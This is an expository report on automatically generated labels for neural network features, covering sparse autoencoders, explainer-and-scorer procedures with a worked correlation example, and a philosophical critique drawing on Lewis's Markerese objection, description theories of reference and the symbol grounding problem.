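# Semantic grounding of automatically generated explanations of neural network features

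## How features are found and labelled automatically

Automated interpretability is a method for describing the internal units of a neural network in plain language. A researcher picks one unit, collects texts on which it takes high values, and has a language model write a short phrase describing what the texts have in common. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical phrases. The method exists because large networks contain too many units for people to inspect by hand.

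The phrase that labels a unit is itself a piece of language, and the model that writes it had learned to use words like "horse" before it processed any data about the unit. The phrase may therefore take meaning for granted rather than explain what the unit means. It may also face the regress objection that philosophers have long raised against theories on which a word refers to whatever fits an associated list of properties. Whether either problem arises depends on details of the method.

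### Neurons and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer of the model recomputes that vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in the feed-forward part. Its value on a given token is its activation, and it "fires" when that value is positive. "Activation" can also mean the whole vector that a layer produces for an input. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

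Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to request web pages.

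The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This works because most things are absent from most texts. For example, a passage rarely contains both Korean and an HTTP request, so the two can share neurons with little interference.

Crowding may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several kinds of input, though. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on only the first kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens for the other kinds. Its average loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two of the four kinds, the model always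 splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two kinds, even without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the recognisable patterns lie along combinations of neurons, researchers should look for those combinations. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that they train on the activation vectors of the first.

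An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, usually many more of them than x has entries, with every negative result set to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across the neurons scaled to length one, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ(x). The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero on any given input, which is why the method is called "sparse". There are more features than neurons, so without the penalty infinitely many sets of values fᵢ(x) would rebuild the same vector equally well.

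In this report, a feature is any internal unit being interpreted, whether a single neuron or a direction in activation space. A property is an attribute of things in the world, such as being striped or having four legs. Machine-learning writers often call both "features", which causes confusion.

SAE training uses no verbal labels or categories, so the resulting directions are identified only by number. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions in each SAE were active on any one token. A well-known example is number 31164353 in the largest SAE. Its strongest activations are almost entirely on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones include mentions of other bridges and tourist attractions.

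Features are commonly more specific at high activations than at low ones. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and that share rises from 25% where the feature barely fires to 98% where it fires strongly. The same team had one of its authors score neurons and SAE features, without knowing which were which, for how well a single hypothesis fitted their behaviour. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The median SAE feature scored 12, and those scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

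It is less clear that SAE directions are the real parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. The number of features also depends on how many directions the researcher gives the SAE. With 512 directions, theirs had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. It had three with 4,096 directions and many more with 16,384.

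### The labelling procedure

A direction with a serial number is of little use until someone can tell what it responds to. People used to work this out by reading examples. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job at OpenAI, and most later work keeps the shape of their procedure. It uses three models: the one under study, an explainer that writes a description, and a scorer that tests it. The description is the feature's label. (Papers also call it an explanation or an interpretation, and call the scorer a simulator.)

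Researchers first run a large body of text through the model under study and record the feature's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and kept the five with the highest activations for the neuron. The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give the figures as 50,000 and 20. The difference does not affect the logic of the method.

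Next, the explainer (GPT-4 in the original work) receives these excerpts, with activations written beside the tokens, and an instruction to summarise the pattern. The prompt also includes a few solved examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives one in which the marked words include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The explainer receives only texts and numbers, and has no access to the network's weights or to anything in the world that the texts might be about.

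The scorer then receives the label and new excerpts without their activations. For each token, it predicts how strongly a feature with that label would fire, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the original work, GPT-4 was also the scorer.

The last step compares the predictions with the true activations. The label's grade is the Pearson correlation between the two. With true activations a₁, a₂, … of mean ā and predictions p₁, p₂, … of mean p̄, the correlation is

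r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The correlation equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and is near 0 when the two have no linear relation. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so halving them all leaves the correlation unchanged. If all the predictions are the same, the correlation is undefined because its denominator is zero. Bricken and colleagues, who use a rank-based variant, count such cases as 0.

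Correlation was used from the start as a substitute for a more demanding test. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, that test replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's output changes. If the label captures everything that matters about the neuron, the output should hardly change. The test takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable approximation.

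In a summary published under the same title, OpenAI reported labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted a representative label: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Stricter tests soon found errors even in GPT-4's most confident labels (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023).

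Automatic labelling is now routine. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, shows labels with the name of the model that wrote them, and by May 2026 visitors could have a current model generate a new label. The labels vary in quality. For one neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the label is a statement that there is "not enough information provided" to determine what the neuron does.

### A worked example

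The following example is invented and smaller than any real case, and it uses one activation per text, whereas real scoring uses one per token. Suppose a feature has these activations on six texts, and an explainer has proposed two rival labels.

| Text (invented) | True activation | Predicted from "horses" | Predicted from "horses, or cows at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two horses grazed beside the fence. | 9 | 10 | 10 |
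| She saddled her horse before breakfast. | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| In the dark paddock something tossed its head and stamped; it was a cow. | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| The invoice is due on Friday. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simmer the sauce for ten minutes. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The council approved the new car park. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third text describes a cow, in words that would suit a horse.

The true activations sum to 23, so their mean is 23/6, or about 3.83. Their deviations from the mean are 5.17, 4.17, 2.17 and −3.83 three times. Their squares add up to 92.83.

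Take the label "horses". Its predictions have a mean of 20/6, or about 3.33, so they deviate by 6.67 on each of the first two texts and by −3.33 on each of the other four. The squares add up to 133.33. Multiplying the two sets of deviations text by text gives 34.44, 27.78, −7.22 and then 12.78 three times, for a total of 93.33. The negative term comes from the cow, where the true activation is above average and the prediction below it. Hence

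r = 93.33 / √(92.83 × 133.33) = 93.33 / 111.26 ≈ 0.84

For "horses, or cows at night" the mean prediction is 5, and every prediction lies exactly 5 above or below it. The squares add up to 150. The products are 25.83, 20.83, 10.83 and then 19.17 three times, for a total of 115. Hence

r = 115 / √(92.83 × 150) = 115 / 118.00 ≈ 0.97

The longer label scores higher, and its score is below a perfect 1 only because the label predicts the same value for all three animals, while the true activations range from 6 to 9.

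### Later ways of scoring

Since 2023 researchers have changed most parts of this method. Feldhus and Kopf sort the ways of grading a label into five families: predicting the feature's activations (as above), checking which inputs the label fits, testing effects on the model's output, comparing the label with a known correct answer, and asking people.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection, the best-known alternative to predicting activations. They reasoned that an SAE feature fires on very few texts, so a good label should above all distinguish those texts from the rest. The scorer receives the label and a batch of five whole texts, and answers 1 or 0 for each. In the invented case, the scorer would classify five of the six texts correctly using the label "horses" and all six using "horses, or cows at night". On real SAE features, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51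 for random labels, which is about chance.

In a companion test called fuzzing, the scorer sees text with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since the scores can differ widely. One of their labels, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on predicted activations, because the scorer could easily recognise such an address but could not tell which part of it the feature fired on. People's ratings of how well labels fitted texts correlated best with fuzzing (a rank correlation of 0.69), then with predicted activations (0.60) and detection (0.59).

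Cost was a major reason for these changes. Paulo and colleagues estimated that, with an open model as scorer, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features and the cheapest form of activation prediction costs $3,600. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of that work, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Human scorers remain an option for small samples. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) settled on three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at around $2.20 per neuron-label pair.

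The label also depends on which texts the explainer sees. Bills and colleagues showed it the texts that activated the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the feature's whole range of activations, which gave better scores on average. For one feature, the top texts produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, of the television series, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But a wider sample can also obscure the pattern. For another feature, the top texts produced a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54.

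Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. For such cases, they amplify the feature and grade the label by how well it matches the resulting text. A more recent proposal, in the LessWrong post *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, is to give the explainer the output of natural language autoencoders, which are models trained to describe an activation in words and reconstruct the activation from that description.

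### Vehicle, content, reference and grounding

Philosophers have terms for discussing whether any of these labels states what a feature means. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as the invented feature having the value 9. The content is what that state represents, if anything. In this example, it might be that a horse is present.

Reference is the relation between a word or state and the thing or kind it is about, such as the relation between the word "horse" and horses. Grounding is the set of facts that give a word or state its content. To say that the invented feature represents horses is to make a claim about its content. Adding that it does so because texts about horses made it fire during training is a claim about grounding, which could be false even if the feature does represent horses.

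## What it means for an explanation to presuppose meaning

### Three questions about a feature

Someone who asks what a feature means could be asking which inputs it responds to (the response question), what it represents for its network (the content question), or what makes it represent that (the grounding question).

A record of the feature's activations answers the response question. For the invented feature in the worked example, this record begins with the column of true activations, including the 6 on the cow in the dark paddock, and extends to texts that nobody has tried yet. A researcher can fill in that column without any view on whether the feature represents anything.

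Answering the content question takes more, because a representation can be right or wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a state has the function of representing X, activating it for Y is an error. If the invented feature represents horses, its activation of 6 on the cow is a mistake, but if it represents horses or cows at night, the same activation is correct. The activations are identical in both cases. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, of which a record of responses can show only the first: the activations correlate with the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

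In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a real case in which what a feature responds to may differ from what it represents. Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers observes that a system can be sycophantic without using the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. On the face of it, the direction indicates a trait of the model without representing anything.

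He illustrates the gap between content and grounding with the sign "+", which means addition, perhaps in virtue of how a community uses it. Schoolchildren know what "+" means, but hardly any could begin to explain why it means that.

### Two senses of "feature"

The field's vocabulary makes these questions easy to confuse. In the 2024 post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) describe features as things inside a network, connected by weights, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things in the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but also apply it to curve detectors and directions in activation space.

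Williams traces the confusion to a failure to distinguish vehicles from contents. Once researchers distinguish them, they can ask what a vision model represents (dogs, or only fluffy-looking things?) and, separately, which neurons, directions or layers represent it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add that the field also needs a theory of content, which would explain how particular contents get assigned to particular vehicles. Such a theory would answer the grounding question. Without one, they argue, it is hard to tell a representation that helps to explain the model's behaviour from a mere correlation between activity and input.

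The word "feature" is still ambiguous, even though the problem has been diagnosed. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may refer to a neuron, a direction or a component of a circuit, and this variety reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. All three are vehicles, the parts of a network that might carry content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) instead applies the word to any model representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which builds content into the definition. On that usage, a direction with no recognisable content is not a feature, and anyone who reports finding a "horse feature" has already taken a position on what it represents.

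### Where the procedure relies on meaning

Much of the labelling procedure does not depend on meaning. A computer can train an SAE, record activations, rank excerpts and calculate a correlation even for texts in a language nobody can read. The procedure does depend on meaning at five other points.

An explanation first presupposes meaning in the choice of texts. Ranking excerpts takes no understanding, but people decide which texts go into the pool by knowing what the texts are about. If the pool in the worked example had contained no texts about animals at night, the labels "horses" and "horses, or cows at night" would have led to the same predictions for every excerpt and received the same score.

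The explainer then has to read the texts, because the pattern is often not in the strings. "Over the moon" and "till the cows come home" share only the word "the", and only a reader who knows both idioms would group them together. SAE training needs no annotated data, but Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that this only moves the annotation work to the labelling stage. Chalmers has a related worry about the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Claude itself did the interpreting. Deciding whether a direction responds to bridges requires knowing which inputs show bridges, and he finds it "somewhat questionable" that the method takes Claude's own analysis as the truth about that.

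A third contribution comes from the words of the label. "Horses" applies to horses because English speakers use the word that way. They did so long before the network existed, and the feature did not contribute to that usage.

Scoring also requires understanding those words. Predicting a high activation on a sentence about a mare, for example, requires knowing that mares are horses. Davies and Khakzar warn that errors could compound when one language model writes the labels and another grades them, and that both may be the same type of model as the one under study.

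A reader who sees the label "horses" beside a feature concludes that the feature represents horses. The score supports only the weaker claim that the feature is active on texts about horses. Davies and Khakzar make a similar point about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property of an input from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

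### The presupposition argument

These dependencies suggest a general charge against automatic labels. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. A label is a meaningful piece of language.
2. Its meaning comes from the explainer and its readers.
3. An account that takes meaning as given does not explain what meaning consists in.
4. Therefore a label does not explain what the meaning of a feature consists in.

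Premise 3 is too strong, because every theory of meaning is stated in a language that its readers have to understand. The sentence "This neuron represents edges because edges made it fire in the environment where the animal evolved" may be false, but it offers an explanation even though every word in it is meaningful. A better premise is that an account explains what a thing's meaning consists in only if it cites facts that give the thing its meaning, and those facts don't include someone's grasp of the same meaning. The argument still works with this premise, since a label such as "edges" is only a phrase and cites no facts.

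Using the score to supply the missing "because" still presupposes meaning. A defender could say that the feature represents horses because its activations correlate with what a scorer predicts from the word "horses". This cites a fact, but part of that fact is that the scorer understands "horses", so the defender explains why the feature is about horses by relying on something else that is about horses. The argument is therefore strong against labels as answers to the grounding question.

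The objection that labels presuppose meaning does not apply to labels that only describe which inputs make a feature fire. Describing those inputs doesn't require a theory of meaning, so a label can use meaningful words as freely as any other description. For the feature that responds to Arabic script, a list of characters could even replace the label. A label can still be wrong about which inputs make a feature fire, as any description can.

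Whether the argument applies to the content question is open to dispute. People often state a content by using words that have it. "*Schnee* means snow" is true and useful to an English speaker learning German, even though it doesn't analyse "snow". But the explainer has to answer in its own vocabulary, so it will give an English phrase even to a feature whose content no English phrase fits. Chalmers allows that a system might have attitudes to propositions that our language cannot express, and that recording them could require new notation. Choosing between "horses" and "horses, or cows at night" as the content also means deciding whether the 6 on the cow was a mistake, and the procedure decides that by correlation. It selected the longer label, which counts the 6 as correct, because that improved the fit.

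I think the labels' defenders have the stronger argument in the first exchange, on any ordinary view of translation. But the point about error still stands, and a label must be supported by other evidence before it can count as a statement of content.

Interventions can supply some of the grounding for an explanation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, if a feature corresponds to a concept, strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with that concept. For example, when researchers amplify the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude talks obsessively about the bridge. Davies and Khakzar caution that this shows only that the feature contributes to the output. Other features may contribute just as much, and the intervention may have disturbed more than its target. Someone also has to read the output and recognise that it is about the bridge.

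### Lewis on semantic markers

The complaint that a translation is not yet an explanation is much older than automatic labels. In the 1960s some linguists held that to interpret a sentence is to assign it a compound of "semantic markers"; "bachelor", for example, might become HUMAN, MALE, UNMARRIED. Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, replied that the markers are just more symbols, in an artificial language he nicknamed Markerese. He wrote that "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics", and argued that we could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true.

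SAE features invite the comparison. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers the idea that a model captures the meaning of "king" as a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Those look very like semantic markers. (Grindrod raises the idea as a challenge to his own view, and goes on to resist it.)

In its simplest form, the objection does not apply to labels, because people who read the label "horses" speak English and know which animals the word applies to, whereas nobody speaks Markerese. Lewis foresaw this point. He allowed that translation into Markerese could substitute for real semantics if we had "tacit competence" as speakers of Markerese, and added that Latin might serve as well. Likewise, "equi" would work as well as "horses" for a scorer and a reader who knew Latin. So a label does inform its readers, but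 it relies on linguistic competence that the procedure does not explain.

The scorer's competence is more doubtful than the reader's. Grindrod describes a worry that language models capture a word's meaning by its proximity to other words, without the connections to the world that would complete it. If that is true of the scorer, then "horses" may be little more to it than a marker of Markerese, and a high score could come from matching symbols with symbols. But holists think an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions, and Grindrod defends holism as the picture of meaning built into language models. A holist has less reason to accept Lewis's demand that semantics deal with relations between symbols and non-symbols. *The History and Prehistory of Natural-Language Semantics* reports that versions of Lewis's truth-conditional answer dominated the field until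 recently.

Lewis's positive proposal also helps to show what a label does. He suggested asking what a meaning does and then finding something that does it. The meaning of a common noun determines which things the noun applies to in various possible situations, so he modelled part of that meaning as a function from situations to sets of things. (His "situations" are packages of factors that include a possible world, a time, a place and a speaker.) A label together with a scorer also gives a function, but a different one:

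- the noun "horse": situation → set of things the noun applies to
- the label "horses" with a scorer: text → predicted activations

The labelling procedure tests only the function from texts to activations. In the situation the third invented text describes, the animal in the paddock is not in the set for "horse", whatever the feature's activation on that text. To get from one function to the other, a researcher would have to know which activations are correct, which is the same content question.

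Lewis separated semantics from the study of the psychological and social facts that make one possible language the one a population uses. He thought that mixing the two topics only caused confusion. His distinction matches the one between content and grounding. Lewis aimed the Markerese objection at theories of content, so a labeller cannot escape it by promising to deal with grounding later.

### The deflationary reply

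A defender of automatic labels may answer that this is too much to expect of them. A label is a prediction about activations, much as a forecast of rain is a prediction about the weather. The weather has no meaning, and a forecaster doesn't presuppose one by using the word "rain".

For many purposes this is a good reply. A label that predicts the activations badly gets a low score, no matter how fluent the explainer is. An engineer who wants to find the features that respond to HTTP requests can search the labels for "HTTP" without a theory of content. Similarly, Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" operationally, without an account of what grounds the relation or fixes its content. They consider this use helpful and well motivated in engineering.

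Landau and Keren object when researchers draw broad conclusions from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models come to resemble one another as they grow because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from such comparisons. Landau and Keren argue that these can show that two models organise information alike, but not why a given internal state has one content rather than another.

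The weather analogy also leaves out the scorer. We can check a forecast directly against a rain gauge, but a label makes no numerical prediction until a scorer reads it and guesses how strongly the feature activates. A low score might therefore be due to a poor label or a poor scorer.

Weather represents nothing, so if labels are like weather reports, they describe only what a feature responds to. Anyone who relies on the reply therefore cannot infer "represents X" from "active on texts about X", or call the feature the model's concept of X.

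### What researchers claim

Many researchers treat a network's features as representing things outside the network. Anthropic presented Templeton and colleagues' work as a map of a language model's mind, and announced that it had identified how millions of concepts are represented there. Williams and colleagues regard such claims as typical. They argue that explaining a network by its features means explaining its behaviour by internal components whose function is to carry content about things outside it. They acknowledge that machine-learning writers sometimes call any intermediate activation pattern a representation, but presume that these writers chose the word because they assume the pattern has a representational function.

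Chalmers wants interpretability to go beyond conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, to propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or having the goal of winning a game. Concepts alone can leave out the most important information. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The proposition alone is not enough either, because a system that represents a certain group as unsuccessful might believe that the group is unsuccessful or have that as a goal.

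Chalmers proposes a challenge he calls thought logging. A second system would take in the computational facts about an AI system, perhaps with facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the first system's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess-playing system contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers thinks SAEs could help with a more modest version. An SAE run alongside a model would produce a log of active features, and a log of concepts if we could tell which features are concepts. He uses "feature" as the neutral word because some interpretable units may correspond to propositions, attitudes or traits like sycophancy.

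Such a log would consist largely of English, and Chalmers does not regard that as a defect. He borrows its format from a later paper by Lewis about how to interpret a person, Karl, from the physical facts alone. An entry records that Karl believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition expressed by a certain sentence, which may be in our language. The entry openly uses the meaning of our sentence to specify what Karl believes, and a separate theory about which facts give a state its content justifies the entry. Chalmers hopes that such a theory, combined with knowledge of a network's workings, would let researchers determine the network's attitudes. Automatic labelling can supply phrases for the log, but researchers would still need the theory to justify the entries, and Chalmers admits that nobody has anything close to a complete one.

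Choosing words for the log raises a separate difficulty. On a widely held view, what a word or thought refers to depends partly on the environment in which it is used. "Water" refers to H₂O here, but would refer to something else on a planet whose lakes held a different liquid that looked the same. If so, an interpreter who knew only the network's internal states could not tell whether to write "water". Chalmers suggests that the interpreter can usually write an associated description instead, such as "the clear liquid around here", without losing much explanatory power. But "clear" and "liquid" need meanings too, and the same difficulty could arise for them.

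## Theories on which a term refers to whatever matches its description, and the regress against them

Replacing "water" with "the clear liquid around here" applies the description theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. In *Reference*, Devitt (1998) takes the central question about reference to be what makes a term refer to the thing it refers to. On the description theory, the term refers to that thing because the thing has the properties that speakers have in mind. This explanation works only if something has already connected the speakers, or the words of their description, to those properties.

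### Three versions of the theory

"Feature-match theory" is an umbrella name for the theories that share this idea. (The "features" in the name are properties of things.)

The single-description version treats a name as short for one definite description. "Aristotle" might be short for "the last great philosopher of antiquity", in which case it refers to Aristotle because he was that philosopher. The view grew out of work by Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, and it appealed partly because it solved puzzles about names. The ancient Greeks used "Hesperus" for a star they saw in the evening and "Phosphorus" for one they saw in the morning, and both turned out to be Venus. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative in a way that "Hesperus is Hesperus" is not. If a name contributed only its bearer to a sentence's meaning, the two sentences should mean the same thing. The single-description version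 explains the difference by treating the two names as short for different descriptions.

Speakers associate different descriptions with the same name, and some of those descriptions are false. John Searle and Peter Strawson therefore proposed the cluster version of the theory in the late 1950s, in which a name is associated with many descriptions and refers to whatever satisfies most, or enough, of them.

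The property-list version applies to general terms such as "tiger" and "lemon". Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* quotes Hilary Putnam's 1970 summary, in which a conjunction of properties gives the meaning of "lemon". Putnam added that this is trivially correct if the list may include being a lemon. The theory is interesting only when the list leaves such properties out.

One formula covers all three versions. Suppose speakers associate n properties with a term and give each a weight w. For any thing x, let hᵢ(x) be 1 if x has the i-th property and 0 if it doesn't. Then

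score(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x)

On these theories, a name refers to the thing that scores highest on matching its description, if that score is high enough. A general term applies to everything that scores at or above some threshold. The single-description version uses one property, while the cluster version uses many and sets the threshold below the maximum score. A strict property list sets the threshold at the maximum, so anything that lacks even one property is excluded.

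Devitt's typical list for "tiger" includes being large, carnivorous, four-legged, feline and striped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "large", "feline" and "striped" have weight 2, the other two have weight 1, and the threshold is 7. An ordinary tiger scores 8. A tiger that has lost a leg scores 7 and still counts, although a strict list would exclude it. Lions and tabby cats score 6 and zebras score 5, so they are excluded. But an unstriped tiger also scores 6, so the weighted list still excludes some tigers.

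The rule that a term refers to whatever best fits its description comes from Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). In his example, a detective supposes that one person committed a series of murders and calls that person "Jack the Ripper". If nobody did everything the detective attributes to the Ripper, the name may still refer to whoever came closest. If two people came equally close, it refers equally to both.

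### Reference on both sides of the definition

The formula above treats it as settled which property each entry on the list contributes. But the entry for stripes is the word "striped", and it contributes stripes rather than spots only because "striped" applies to striped things. To make this explicit, let A("striped", x) be 1 if the word "striped" applies to x and 0 if it doesn't. The theory of "tiger" then becomes:

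A("tiger", x) = 1 if and only if 2A("large", x) + A("carnivorous", x) + A("four-legged", x) + 2A("feline", x) + 2A("striped", x) ≥ 7

The theory was supposed to explain A, the relation between words and the things they apply to, but A appears on both sides. The explanation isn't yet circular, since the word "tiger" appears only on the left. It resembles the rule f(n) = n × f(n − 1), which gives each value of f in terms of the one before. If f(0) = 1, the rule produces the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, and if f(0) = 5, it produces five times those numbers. The rule is correct in both cases, but it can't determine any value of f without a starting value from outside the rule.

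A defender might reply that speakers associate "tiger" with the properties themselves rather than with words for them. Something must then connect a speaker's thoughts to stripes rather than spots. If that connection depends on further descriptive thoughts about stripes, the same problem arises again. Lewis prefers to explain the content of thoughts before the meaning of words, but he expects this to move the problem rather than avoid it.

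Devitt and Kim Sterelny presented the problem as an argument in their textbook *Language and Reality*, and Devitt restates it in his encyclopedia entry. If a description theory of "tiger" is right, it explains the reference of "tiger" by the reference of words such as "carnivorous" and "striped", which then needs explaining too. Another description theory would explain it by the reference of still more words. However often we repeat the step, some reference remains unexplained. So if any words refer at all, some must refer because of a direct relation to the world.

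Devitt and Sterelny think the description theory of "tiger" is false as well as incomplete, but the regress argument shows only that it is incomplete, and a description theorist can accept that.

Those who reject the theory that a term refers to whatever matches its description do so partly because of objections that Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan made famous around 1970. Many people know only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, which is true of several men. Almost everyone who has heard of Giuseppe Peano thinks of him as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind in fact discovered. Yet these people succeed in referring to Cicero and Peano.

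According to these arguments from ignorance and error, a whole description can pick out nobody in particular or the wrong person, even when the words in it, such as "Roman" and "orator", refer. A scholar who knew everything about Cicero would avoid these problems but still face the regress, because her longer description contains more words whose reference needs explaining. An ignorant speaker could borrow the reference from Joe by using the description "the person Joe was talking about yesterday". That may help with ignorance, but it adds "person", "Joe" and "talking" to the words that need explaining.

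### Where the chain can go

If we trace "tiger" to "striped", "striped" to the words that describe stripes, and so on, the chain can continue forever, return to a word already used, or reach words that refer without descriptions.

A language has finitely many words, so in a language of N words, a chain of words must return to an earlier word after at most N steps. A defender could suppose that the chain runs through infinitely many concepts in the speaker's mind, but then a finite person would need infinitely many concepts to refer to a tiger. Even an infinite chain would not be enough, because each concept would refer provided that the next one did, and nothing would ever meet that condition.

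Devitt gives an example of circular descriptions, in which a speaker knows only that Cicero denounced Catiline and that Catiline is the man Cicero denounced. He concludes that on the description theory neither name refers. But terms can acquire their reference together, as Lewis shows by giving his detective a second suspect, Jill the Slasher. The detective says what Jack did, what Jill did and how the two are related, and if exactly one couple fits, both names refer. He can do this because words like "murder" already have meanings. Devitt's speaker has only one such word, "denounced", and countless pairs of people fit, which is another way to explain the failure. A circle of descriptions therefore prevents the names from referring only when it has too few connections to words outside it.

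Making the circle larger creates another problem. Suppose that the reference of every term in a scientific theory depends on all the others. Scientists usually replace a theory because it describes the world inaccurately, and Devitt points out that no term in such a theory would ever have referred to anything. The same will probably prove true of present theories. Lewis softens this result by counting whatever comes closest to fitting the description as the referent.

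The remaining option is for the chain to stop at words that refer by some other means. Devitt thinks the most plausible candidates are indexicals, such as "this" and "here", which seem to connect language to the world most directly. "This table" refers to a certain table because the speaker is perceiving it, whatever description she might give of it. Feature-match theory then explains only how some words get their reference from others, and a different theory has to explain the rest.

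The theory that some words refer through a direct relation to things may apply to more words than the description theorist intended. If such a relation can connect "striped" to striped things, it might also connect "tiger" to tigers. But the theory will not apply to every word. Raatikainen notes that even the leading critics of description theories accepted that some terms are descriptive: Kripke gave "Jack the Ripper", Putnam "vixen", and Devitt and Sterelny "pediatrician".

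### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrates the circle with a person trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each string of characters they look up leads to others that are just as meaningless to them, so they never find out what anything means. Someone who already speaks another language might succeed by relying on that language and on knowledge of the world, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, but someone learning Chinese as a first language has neither.

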